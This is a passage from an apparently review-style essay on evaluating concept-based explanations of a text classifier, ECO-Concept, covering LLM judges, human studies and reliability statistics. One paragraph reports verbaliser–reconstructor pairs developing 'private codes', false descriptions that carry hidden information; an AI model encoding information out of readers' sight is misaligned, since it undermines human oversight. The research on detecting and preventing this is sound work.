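Sun and colleagues report that ECO-Concept needs about 22.2% more resources than Cockatiel, without saying whether this means computing time, money or both. They consider this worthwhile for a 25% improvement in comprehensibility. The 25% figure agrees with the combined results on the three concept measures. But if the table above is right, about two-thirds of the improvement came before the feedback, which raised the combined result by only about 7%. The extra resources are needed only in training, since the finished classifier runs without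 GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini.

### Training on the measure

Language models supply the training targets and also judge two of the three outcomes, the share of concepts with a meaning and the share that are unique. A rise in these two measures may therefore mean that the concepts became clearer, or that they became more like the concepts GPT-4o easily summarises.

Suppose a concept responds to faint praise, such as "drinkable enough". GPT-4o might summarise it as "praise for the beer", and GPT-4o-mini would then mark ordinary praise. Training would move the concept towards ordinary praise, which is easier to describe. The concept would count as a success, but the classifier would have lost a subtle pattern that people could have understood.

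*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) connects this kind of problem with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It argues that optimising detection scores reliably produces broad descriptions, whether or not they identify a particular feature. It reports that even expert-written descriptions of SAE features have a collision rate of 82.1%, where a collision means that one description fits several features.

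ECO-Concept has some protection against collisions because each token's activation is divided among the concepts. If two concepts both have the summary "positive words" and GPT-4o-mini marks "superb" for both, their activations can't both be 1. The combined error on that word is lowest, at 0.5, when each activation is 0.5. The full penalty applies only when the same review is among the marked texts for both concepts.

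Topic coherence is the best automatic evidence that the feedback did more than tailor the concepts to GPT-4o. ECO-Concept doesn't train on topic coherence, which rose by 0.02 to 0.05 on all seven datasets if the "all" figures come from before the feedback. But topic coherence is not entirely independent of how easily a language model can summarise a concept. A concept for "malt", "hops" and "yeast" is easy to summarise and also has high coherence. Coherence may also be low for a concept that people understand, such as one for "although" and "however", which a grammarian would recognise at once. The experiments with people, which did not rely on a language model to judge the concepts, are a more direct check.

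Another weakness is that the marked texts are no longer held out once their marks become training targets. Sun and colleagues don't report an agreement score on texts not used in training. The classifier probably can't memorise the marks, because this phase adjusts only 20 prototypes and a small set of weights, but it could still adapt to GPT-4o-mini's tendencies. A stronger test would use fresh texts and a summariser and marker from another developer. If the number of concepts with a meaning still rose, GPT-4o's tendencies would be a less likely explanation for the increase.

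Recent work that trains on comparable scores usually changes the explainer, not the concepts. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, tests explanations of why a reward model prefers one response to another, then uses the results to train the model that writes the explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also trains explainers, on a subset of SAE features, but uses the simulation score to evaluate them and holds back 1,550 features for testing. ECO-Concept's automatic evaluation lacks this separation between training and testing.

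Natural language autoencoders come closer to ECO-Concept because their training reward is also a reconstruction error. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained such a pair on activations from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and the descriptions contained real information. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to identify attributes such as a writer's native language, phrasing the question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, it was more accurate when it read a few of the descriptions instead of the writer's text.

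But the two models can adapt to each other. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), pairs trained in an artificial setting with known facts consistently developed "private codes", false statements that the reconstructor still relied on. Rewarding the verbaliser for accurate statements raised the accuracy score, but only by changing which sentences the score counted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a common precaution, which is to penalise the verbaliser for drifting from its initial writing style so that people can still understand the descriptions.

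ECO-Concept should be much less prone to private codes, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do not change during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* eliminated such codes in a similar way, by training the model under study instead of the models that explain it. Its method, RECAP, trains the model so that a simple readout can recover chosen facts from its activations. However, RECAP takes its targets from outside the model, whereas ECO-Concept's targets depend on how GPT-4o happened to summarise each concept.

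### Understandable concepts without language-model feedback

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, look for understandable concepts without asking a language model to judge them. Their method, ClassifSAE, starts with a language model that already classifies texts and trains an SAE on one vector per text, taken from the point where the model is about to give its label. They add two things to an ordinary SAE:

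- A small classifier learns to reproduce the model's labels from a limited set of features, 20 in the experiments. This concentrates the relevant information in those features.
- A penalty discourages features from being active in more than 10% of texts. In a batch of 200 texts, a feature's 20 strongest activations are free, and all its others add to the loss.

Le Bail and colleagues also avoid language-model judges in their evaluation, because these judgements depend on the prompt. Their main measure, ConceptSim, is the average similarity between all pairs of texts that activate a concept, calculated using a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences as vectors. They tested ClassifSAE on four datasets with seven language models. Averaged over the datasets, it had the highest ConceptSim for six of the models. For the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, Concept-Shap scored slightly higher,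 at 0.39 against 0.37 on a standardised scale.

They also measured how often the predicted label changes when they remove a concept from a text that activates it. HI-Concept, a competing method that trains specifically for a large effect of this kind, did best on six of the seven models. With BERT, removing one of HI-Concept's concepts changed 30% of the labels, compared with 10% for ClassifSAE. But HI-Concept's ConceptSim was lower than Concept-Shap's for every model. HI-Concept did well on the property it trained for and worse on another, which is a reason to judge ECO-Concept by more than GPT-4o's verdicts.

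ClassifSAE's own measure, ConceptSim, is also partly tied to its training. A concept that is active on every text has the average similarity of the whole dataset, so the training penalty on frequent activation makes a higher ConceptSim possible. ConceptSim also tends to be higher for concepts about a topic than for those about tone or grammar, because texts on the same topic often have similar vectors.

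For the largest model, ClassifSAE trained in 14 minutes on AG News, while HI-Concept took 84. It is hard to tell whether ClassifSAE's concepts are more understandable than ECO-Concept's, because the two papers share two datasets but no measure of concept quality. ClassifSAE also gives each concept one activation per text, so there would be no token activations to compare with a marker's highlights. Detection would be more suitable, since it only requires judging whether a whole text activates the concept.

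Extra training terms don't always make concepts easier to describe. *C²R* (2026) adds a term that makes an SAE's features more consistent across texts. In an automated test of 128 features per SAE, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the term did not significantly change how well descriptions predicted the features' activity on new text.

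## Whether a good score means that people understand the concept

A high agreement score shows that GPT-4o-mini could use a concept's summary to find that concept in new text. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that people could find it too, and call the language models "human proxies". They support this assumption with surveys in which people rated the language models' work and experiments in which people answered questions about the concepts.

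### How people rated the summaries and highlights

Sun and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey service. In one survey, 42 people saw each concept's summary with three of its top-activating examples and rated how far they agreed with the summary, from 1 to 5. In another, 21 people rated GPT-4o-mini's highlights in three texts per concept. Three people rated each concept. The table gives the average ratings and the results of a separate experiment in which people looked for the odd one out among four texts.

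| Dataset | Rating of summaries | Rating of highlights | Odd one out: ECO-Concept | Cockatiel | Concept-Shap | ProtoTEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 4.23 | 4.56 | 77% | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Beer reviews | 4.21 | 4.24 | 75% | 63% | 48% | 50% |
| Hotel reviews | 4.45 | 4.40 | 77% | 67% | 48% | 48% |
| Film reviews | 4.56 | 4.62 | 90% | 83% | 63% | 68% |
| News topics | 4.63 | 4.42 | 90% | 77% | 68% | 75% |
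| Twitter news | 4.39 | 4.33 | 87% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| Citations | 4.14 | 4.18 | 70% | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The ratings are high on every dataset, but people were judging finished work, and accepting a plausible set of highlights is easier than producing the same ones from a summary. The highlight survey also left out every concept for which GPT-4o had found no meaning, eight of the 20 on three of the datasets.

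The surveys included no wrong summaries either, so it's unclear what a bad one would have scored. For the invented concept that responds to praise for the taste of a beer, people might well give "positive words" a 4, because it fits the three top examples they read. An average of 4.2 for the real summaries would then mean little.

The highlight ratings are mainly evidence of how well the marker follows the summary. Someone who sees the summary "colour words" and a text with every colour word highlighted should give it a 5, even if the concept activates on only half of them. To test the summary on people, a researcher could give them the summary and an unhighlighted review, ask them to highlight it themselves, and compare their highlights with the concept's activations.

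### Finding the odd one out

In the odd-one-out experiment, participants saw four highlighted examples and picked the one that did not belong to the same concept as the others. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Three people answered each question, and the reported accuracies are consistent with one question per concept, or 60 answers per method and dataset. ECO-Concept did best on all seven datasets, although it beat Cockatiel by only one answer on Twitter and one on citations. Across all datasets, people gave 339 correct answers out of 420 for ECO-Concept and 306 for Cockatiel. Luck is less likely to explain this larger gap, though the three answers to each question are not independent.

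The experiment tests the concept without relying on its summary, and it included the concepts that GPT-4o had rejected. This allows a rough comparison between GPT-4o's verdicts and people's success. On film reviews, GPT-4o found a meaning for 13 of the 20 concepts. People gave 60 answers, 39 of them about those 13 concepts, and 54 of the 60 were correct. Even if all 39 were correct, people must have been right in at least 15 of the 21 answers about rejected concepts, where guessing would produce about five correct answers.

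Beer reviews show the opposite. GPT-4o found a meaning for 17 concepts and rejected three. People gave 15 wrong answers, and at most nine of these can have been about the rejected concepts, so at least six were about concepts that GPT-4o considered meaningful.

Some of the success with rejected concepts may be weak evidence that people understand them. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even random directions have top examples that resemble each other, so an outsider may stand out even if nobody could say what the other three have in common. It's also possible that GPT-4o rejected concepts that people would understand.

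The three other methods did not train on GPT-4o's judgements, so they allow another rough check. Comparing them two at a time on each dataset gives 21 pairs. The method with more meaningful concepts according to GPT-4o had the higher human accuracy in 11 pairs and the lower in eight, with two pairs tied, which is little better than chance. Many of the differences are small, and these are comparisons between whole methods, but they give no reason to treat GPT-4o's count as a substitute for asking people.

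### Predicting the classifier's output

An explanation should also help people predict what the classifier will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the utility of an explanation as

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

Sun and colleagues measured both parts with 24 participants and 20 texts each from the beer reviews and AG News. Participants first classified the texts unaided, then received one method's explanation and predicted the classifier's output.

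| Explanation | Beer reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |

By the formula above, ECO-Concept's explanations have a utility of about 17 points on beer reviews and 16 on AG News. With three answers for each of 20 texts, however, its lead over Cockatiel is one answer in 60 on beer reviews and two in 60 on AG News. The experiment suggests that the explanations help, but not that ECO-Concept's help more than Cockatiel's.

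Participants could also predict correctly without understanding the concepts. The explanations included each concept's contribution to the classes, and ECO-Concept's output is the sum of these contributions, so a participant could compare the numbers and ignore the highlighted words. Showing only the summaries and highlights, without the numbers, would make the task depend more on what the concepts mean.

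A clear description can make people's predictions worse. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 32 people used descriptions of behaviour to tell whether texts came from early or late in the training of language-model agents. Most of the descriptions based on SAE features improved their accuracy, but one about diplomacy in foreign languages lowered it by 28%. People were looking for behaviour that several of the text pairs for that description didn't contain.

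### The comparison that is missing

The most direct evidence would be a correlation, across concepts, between the agreement score and how well people identify each concept in new text when given the same summary. Sun and colleagues have people's answers for all their concepts but don't report such a comparison.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a similar test, but without a summary. It covered 56 features from a small language model with 135 million parameters. Each question showed four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and the task was to find the intruder. All five passages had highlighted words, chosen at random in the intruder, so the highlighting alone didn't give away the answer. People found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions about the same features,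 and its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's accuracy.

This is strong evidence that a language model can tell which features people will recognise. However, the people in the experiment were the researchers, and they recognised a pattern from examples rather than applying a description. Their accuracy averaged 78% on passages with the strongest activations, which is within the range for ECO-Concept, and was lower on passages with weaker activations. ECO-Concept's results may therefore be too optimistic about texts in which its concepts respond weakly.

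Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, include the step of writing a description. They worked with topic models, which find groups of related words in a collection and give every document a score for each group, or topic. At least four people judged each of 48 topics, half from Wikipedia articles and half from summaries of bills in the US Congress:

1. Each person read seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic and wrote a label for it.
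2. The person then read seven further documents, with scores from across the whole range, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each fitted the label.
3. Finally, the person ranked these documents by how well they represented the category.

Language models did the same tasks, and most were about as good as a person at rating single documents. The researchers estimated the probability that a model agrees with the human annotators at least as well as a randomly chosen person does, with a small allowance in the model's favour. The probability was 0.56 on Wikipedia and 0.65 on the bills for an OpenAI model, compared with 0.22 and 0.30 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers call the OpenAI model GPT-4o, but the version they list is GPT-4o-mini, which is ECO-Concept's marker.

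To score a whole topic, Hoyle and colleagues measured how closely the ratings followed the topic model's scores for the seven documents. They did this once with people's ratings and once with a language model's, then checked whether the two sets of scores ranked the topics similarly. This is almost the missing test, except that it uses topics instead of learned concepts. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

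| Scores compared with people's scores | Wikipedia | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model on each dataset | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| The OpenAI model | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| One person, compared with the others | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| NPMI, an automatic measure of topic coherence | −0.15 | 0.01 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.22 means that the two sets of scores put 61% of the pairs of topics in the same order, and a τ of 0.48 means that they put 74% in the same order. So a language model can be a fair substitute for a person on single documents but still predict poorly which of two topics people will find clearer. One more person would not predict this much better, because a score based on seven documents is noisy. All these estimates are uncertain, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.18 for the people and the language models.

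The last row also weakens the evidence from topic coherence that the feedback made ECO-Concept's concepts clearer. NPMI is a closely related measure, and it had no relation to how well people could use a topic.

In another experiment, people failed even though the descriptions they were given were accurate. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 SAE features from GPT-2. For each feature, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The researchers then ran the phrases through the model and subtracted the near miss's activation from the highest activation among the other three.

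One feature activates on phrases such as "expected to", which were described as often indicating "anticipation or prediction". A participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. Another feature was described as "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". One participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", but the feature does not activate without it.

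Boggust and colleagues had designed a more formal notation for descriptions, in which the second feature is a time followed by "p.m.". With this notation, people did as well or better on nine of the 12 features. But a short description could also leave out too much. One feature responds to days of the week within full sentences, and because the notation specified only the days, many participants wrote just "Monday", which hardly activated the feature. ECO-Concept's ten-word limit probably prevents distracting detail, but it could cause similar omissions.

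Research on images has produced mixed results. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) concluded that automatic measures of explanations did not represent what matters to people, but *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found correlations above 0.74 between its computed measures and human judgements. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) provides more than 130,000 human responses about single units, which could be used to develop such measures.

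A comparison for ECO-Concept would need more than one classifier. If the correlation across 20 concepts were 0.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the true correlation could be very weak or strong. With all 140 concepts from the seven datasets, the interval would narrow to about 0.36 to 0.61.

### What a low score can mean

A researcher can find out whether the concept, the summary or the marker caused a low score by replacing one part of the test at a time and keeping the texts the same. The figures below are invented correlations for a single concept.

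| | GPT-4o-mini marks the texts | A careful person marks the texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's summary | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| A person's summary | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Changing both the marker and the summary raises the score to 0.80, but changing only one barely helps. This shows that the concept is coherent and that both language models contributed to the low score. A researcher who changed only one at a time would probably conclude that the concept is incoherent.

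Even if all four scores were low, the concept might still have a pattern that nobody had managed to put into words. Paulo and Belrose object to description-based scores for this reason. They count a feature as interpretable if people can tell which texts activate it, whether or not they can say why. An odd-one-out question would test whether people recognise the pattern.

People's disagreements also help to locate the problem. Hoyle and colleagues found that people disagreed with each other mainly about topics that were too broad or had several themes. When people agreed with each other but not with the topic model, the model was more likely to be at fault. One of their topic models sometimes assigned a document entirely to one topic because no other topic fit better. ECO-Concept could make the same mistake with single words, because each token's activations must add up to 1.

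Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replace the single score with four measures:

- **Clarity:** a language model writes texts that fit the description, and the measure shows how reliably they activate the feature more than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** a language model rates whether real texts from across the activation range contain the described concept, and the measure shows how reliably those that do have higher activations.
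- **Purity:** this is the average precision on the same ratings, and it is low when unrelated texts also activate the feature strongly.
- **Faithfulness:** the researchers change the feature's activation while the model writes, and measure how much more often the concept then appears in its output.

One of their examples is a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". Texts written to fit that description might be about leather belts and would not activate the feature, so its clarity is low. But the real texts that activate it strongly do contain the word "belt", so its responsiveness and purity are high. A test like ECO-Concept's, which uses only top-activating texts, could easily miss this mistake. Another feature's description captured only its main meaning, and the low purity showed that the feature was polysemantic.

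A single score can hide these differences. Puri and colleagues took a sample of Llama 3.1 8B neurons whose descriptions came with simulation scores, and compared the top 10% by score with the whole sample. The top group was only marginally better in clarity and responsiveness, and was worse in purity.

They also replaced the language models one at a time. With the same evaluator, GPT-4o's descriptions of SAE features averaged 0.61 for clarity and 0.73 for purity, compared with 0.58 and 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 and 0.35 for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. A better summariser than GPT-4o might therefore raise ECO-Concept's average only a little, though it could still turn poor scores for individual concepts into good ones.

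Replacing the evaluator affected borderline cases most. GPT-4o-mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o to 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the description, 79% of those it rated as clear matches, and only 45% of those it rated as partial matches. Puri and colleagues exclude partial matches from their measures, but ECO-Concept's marker has to label every token yes or no.

### Whose understanding the score measures

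A good score may depend on background knowledge that the intended reader lacks. Suppose GPT-4o summarises a concept as "lacing and head retention". GPT-4o-mini, as the marker, can apply this easily because its training data included plenty about beer. Many people would not know that lacing is the foam left on the inside of a glass, and would mark only the words about the head. The agreement score would be high even though the summary would work only for people who already know about beer.

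Hoyle and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results, where a language model may have written overly specific labels for Wikipedia topics because of its greater knowledge. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image features, the language model Gemma described features and predicted their activations better than people did, even though it read captions instead of looking at the images. This is weak evidence because the direct comparison with people covers only two features. But if a marker outperforms people, its score will tend to overstate how well people understand a concept.

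A low score from a weak model may also underestimate what people can understand. Paulo and Belrose found that people mostly did better than Claude at spotting the intruder, and took this as a sign that language models were not relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

A marker and a reader can also interpret the same words differently. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30% of the neuron explanations from the OpenAI work contain the phrase "related to", and they ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Someone reading a summary can't ask which is meant. Puri and colleagues point out that a language model may also describe a feature for English text without mentioning English, though it would name any other language. A summary such as "colour words" might then mislead someone who uses the classifier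 on German reviews.

A language model may also not need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass explanations when they stand in for people in predicting a classifier's output. A person who knows less about the subject has to rely more on the explanation, and so might do much worse.

For ECO-Concept, the readers we know about were Prolific workers. Of the 42 people who rated the summaries and looked for the odd one out, 37 had at least an undergraduate education. Both of their ratings and their accuracy were lowest on scientific citations. Scientists might have done better on these, and brewers on the beer reviews. If the explanations are for a particular group, a researcher should test a sample of concepts, including some with low scores, on members of that group and report who took part.

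### What the concept does in the model

People can understand a description perfectly and still be wrong about the model. The neuron explanations that Huang and colleagues audited all had simulation scores of at least 0.8, but their average F1 was only 0.56. Higher simulation scores didn't go with higher F1 among these neurons either (the correlation was −0.1). Correlations are usually weaker within such a narrow range of scores, but anyone looking for the best of the high-scoring explanations is choosing within that range.

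Pairing the explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the explanations contained some information. They were much less useful for locating this information in the model. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of the 16 neurons whose explanations were most similar to a given one. It reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained on 16 random neurons from a layer.

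They also applied their replacement test to whole groups of neurons, giving each neuron the value it has on a different prompt. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, comparing years, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities.

For each task, they chose the neurons to replace in three ways: by the scores of the relevant explanations, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test prompts, and at random. On most tasks, the neurons chose by explanation had about as much effect as the random ones, though neurons with explanations about numbers had a somewhat larger effect. The neurons chosen by their activations had a far larger effect on every task, so the model did use neurons that followed the concept, but the explanations did not identify them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely, which is still hundreds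 of neurons, could account for 80% of the effect.

Puri and colleagues found a similar gap with their measures. Their descriptions of SAE features had an average responsiveness of 0.78 but a faithfulness of only about 0.17. For neurons, the figures were 0.74 and 0.01. Part of the gap may come from the faithfulness measure, which cannot detect a feature that suppresses a concept instead of promoting it.

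This gap is easier to close in ECO-Concept, because the classifier's weights show directly how each concept affects the prediction. But the summary leaves out that effect, so someone who reads "words describing how the beer looks" can find those words in a review without knowing whether they count for or against a positive rating. The explanation therefore needs to give the concept's weights alongside its summary.

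## How far the score changes when the test is repeated

A researcher who tests concept 7 twice may get a correlation of 0.96 the first time and 0.80 the second, even though the concept hasn't changed. GPT-4o may write a different summary, GPT-4o-mini may highlight the same review differently, and another sample of reviews may contain harder cases. Two studies measured such changes for tests related to ECO-Concept's, and both found that scores varied too much to rank concepts reliably.

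### Measures of repeatability

An observed score is a stable "true" score plus random error. Reliability is the true scores' share of the variance:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

The simplest way to estimate how far the score changes is to run the same test twice and correlate the two sets of scores. If four concepts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the first run and 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 in the second, the correlation is 0.89, just below the 0.9 that is a common minimum in psychological testing.

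Cronbach's alpha measures consistency across different subsets of text. The researcher scores every concept on each of *J* subsets and adds up each concept's scores:

α = *J* / (*J* − 1) × (variance of the totals − sum of the subset variances) / variance of the totals

Suppose three concepts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on one half of the reviews and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 on the other. The variances are 0.09 and 0.07 for the halves and 0.31 for the totals, so α is 2 × (0.31 − 0.09 − 0.07) / 0.31, or 0.97. The value of α tends to rise with the number of subsets because their errors partly cancel out. With ten similar subsets, it reaches 0.9 even if the scores on any two correlate at only about 0.47.

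For different raters, whether people or language models, Kendall's τ compares the order in which they put the concepts:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four concepts form six pairs. If two raters disagree only about which of the two best concepts comes first, τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

All three measures ignore a change that affects every concept equally. If the second run lowers all scores by 0.2, the correlation is still 1. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can count such a shift as error. It is the share of variance due to stable differences between concepts:

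ICC = variance between concepts / (variance between concepts + variance within concepts)

If four concepts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the first run and each scores 0.2 lower in the second, the simplest version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.74. To estimate the variance between concepts, researchers subtract the part that random error alone would produce, so the ICC can be slightly below zero. The ICC also depends on which concepts are in the test. If they are all about equally good, even small errors make it low.

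### A language-model score below the usual standard

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) checked the reliability of several automatic scores. They used 100 neurons and 100 SAE features, mainly from a middle layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open language model.

One score, LLM-Score, used OpenAI's simulation procedure with GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator, and cost about $1 per concept. When they ran it twice, the two sets of scores correlated at less than 0.9, so they rejected it as unreliable. They plot the correlation as a bar against a line at 0.9 but don't give the figure in the text, so readers can see that it fell short but not exactly by how much. They suspect the cause was randomness in how GPT-4 Turbo picks its output tokens.

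As an alternative, Li and colleagues proposed measures that need no summary and no language-model judge. They find the tokens that most activate a concept, remove each surrounding word in turn to see which ones affect the activation most, and keep the top ten tokens. They then measure how similar these tokens are to each other, in one of four ways:

- UCI = log [(P(*x*, *y*) + ε) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))], which is high if two words occur together more often than chance would predict,
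- UMass = log [(P(*x*, *y*) + ε) / P(*y*)], which is high if *x* often occurs where *y* does,
- EmbDist, which is minus the distance between the two tokens' vectors,
- EmbCos, which is the cosine of the angle between those vectors.

The small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The two vector measures also have an output version, which uses the tokens the model is most likely to produce when the concept is strongly active.

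All of these measures give the same result when repeated on the same text, but their results may differ on other text. Li and colleagues used ten batches of 256 passages, and the consistency of UCI and UMass across subsets was below 0.9. UCI also has another weakness: it can give a low score to related words that rarely occur together. For example, one SAE feature responds to "north", "west", "eastern" and similar words, but a passage often names only one direction. The feature ranked first of 200 on EmbCos and third on LLM-Score, but 172nd on UCI.

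The study also covered seven measures of faithfulness, which track how the model's loss or predictions change when a concept in its internal state is slightly strengthened or removed. One of them, the effect of slight strengthening on the loss, was too inconsistent across subsets. The faithfulness measures correlated at only 0 to 0.3 with the readability measures, so the model did not necessarily rely on the readable concepts.

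To test whether the readability measures match human judgement, three people rated all 200 concepts from 1 to 5, once for the input side and once for the output side. Their ratings agreed well, with τ between 0.74 and 0.81 for input and between 0.72 and 0.77 for output. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the human ratings.

| Measure | Input readability | Output readability |
|---|---|---|
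| LLM-Score | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| EmbDist, input tokens | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| EmbCos, input tokens | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| EmbDist, output tokens | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| EmbCos, output tokens | 0.23 | 0.80 |

Li and colleagues recommend EmbCos as a cheap substitute for human ratings in large evaluations. On the input side, which is the side relevant to ECO-Concept, its advantage in accuracy over LLM-Score is a negligible 0.03, and it trails LLM-Score by 0.02 on Pearson's correlation.

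LLM-Score, the rejected measure, may even be better than EmbCos once its noise is removed, because random error lowers a measure's correlation with anything else. If its reliability were 0.8, a version without random error would correlate with the human ratings at about 0.67 / √0.8, or 0.75. Averaging several runs would bring the correlation closer to that figure. The comparison also favoured EmbCos somewhat, because the raters saw the 20 tokens with the greatest effect on each concept's activation, which is much the same material that EmbCos uses. EmbCos also can't test a summary, because it doesn't use one.

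### Asking a newer model the same thing twice

Models newer than GPT-4 Turbo can also give different scores when a test is repeated. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three language models grade 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays three times each, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, set to zero. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between a model's own runs was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Setting the temperature to zero therefore doesn't guarantee repeatable marks.

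*Rating Roulette* (2025) also found that Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were less consistent when they judged chatbot answers than when they judged summaries. On MTBench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, the same kind of agreement was 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 for DeepSeek and 0.56 for Qwen. Qwen gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61% of cases.

GPT-4o-mini, ECO-Concept's marker, is also the judge in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. Over ten runs on 200 items per task, the 95% intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow, but they are about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so the researchers advise using the ranking only to group models into broad tiers.

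None of these tasks involves marking tokens. GPT-4o-mini would presumably mark "amber" the same way nearly every time and "thick" less consistently.

### Changing one step at a time

Rerunning the same prompt leaves out most of what could differ between two research groups. van der Ben and colleagues (2026) changed four other parts of the procedure separately, using SAE features from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. For each model they aimed for about 250 active features, and they took 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each text collection. They made these changes:

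1. They repeated the test on four text collections: the Pile (a mixture close to the SAEs' training data), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code.
2. They drew ten passages at random from each feature's 100 strongest, five times over, and wrote and scored a new description each time.
3. They had either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini write the descriptions.
4. They rewrote each description in three other ways with the same meaning.

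Every description received scores for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The table gives the ICC for each change, with Pythia first and Apertus second. By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
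| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Summariser | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation scores are very stable when only the wording changes, but almost none of the differences between features persist when new examples are drawn. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, roughly "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the descriptions barely differed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the range to the passages used for scoring. A researcher therefore can't compare the descriptions to check whether the scores are stable.

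The two models' average simulation scores also rose and fell together across the five draws, which the ICC doesn't show. Pythia's averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, and those of Apertus were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Independent noise in hundreds of features would not produce this pattern. Perhaps the same random numbers picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 passages, and some positions were harder to predict than others. The version of the ICC used for draws counts such shared shifts as error. But a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that removing them would raise the ICC only to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, which is still very low.

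Part of the instability may come from how van der Ben and colleagues ran the simulation. They describe it as a prediction for every token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text. A correlation over ten or twenty texts is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens.

Fuzzing's low figures also need some caution, because its averages were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues obtained about 0.75 with their version. If nearly all descriptions get about the same score, small errors are enough to change their order. The results show that this version of fuzzing was unreliable, but a version that separates good descriptions from bad ones might do better.

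The stability across wordings is less doubtful. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them, which might have made them seem more alike. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore repeated this part on Pythia with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini. The ICC was 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, but again low for fuzzing, at 0.33. For ECO-Concept, this suggests that the score would change little if GPT-4o wrote "terms for a beer's appearance" instead of "words describing how the beer looks".

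A limit of ten words, the same as ECO-Concept's, lowered the simulation and detection scores on Apertus but had little effect on Pythia.

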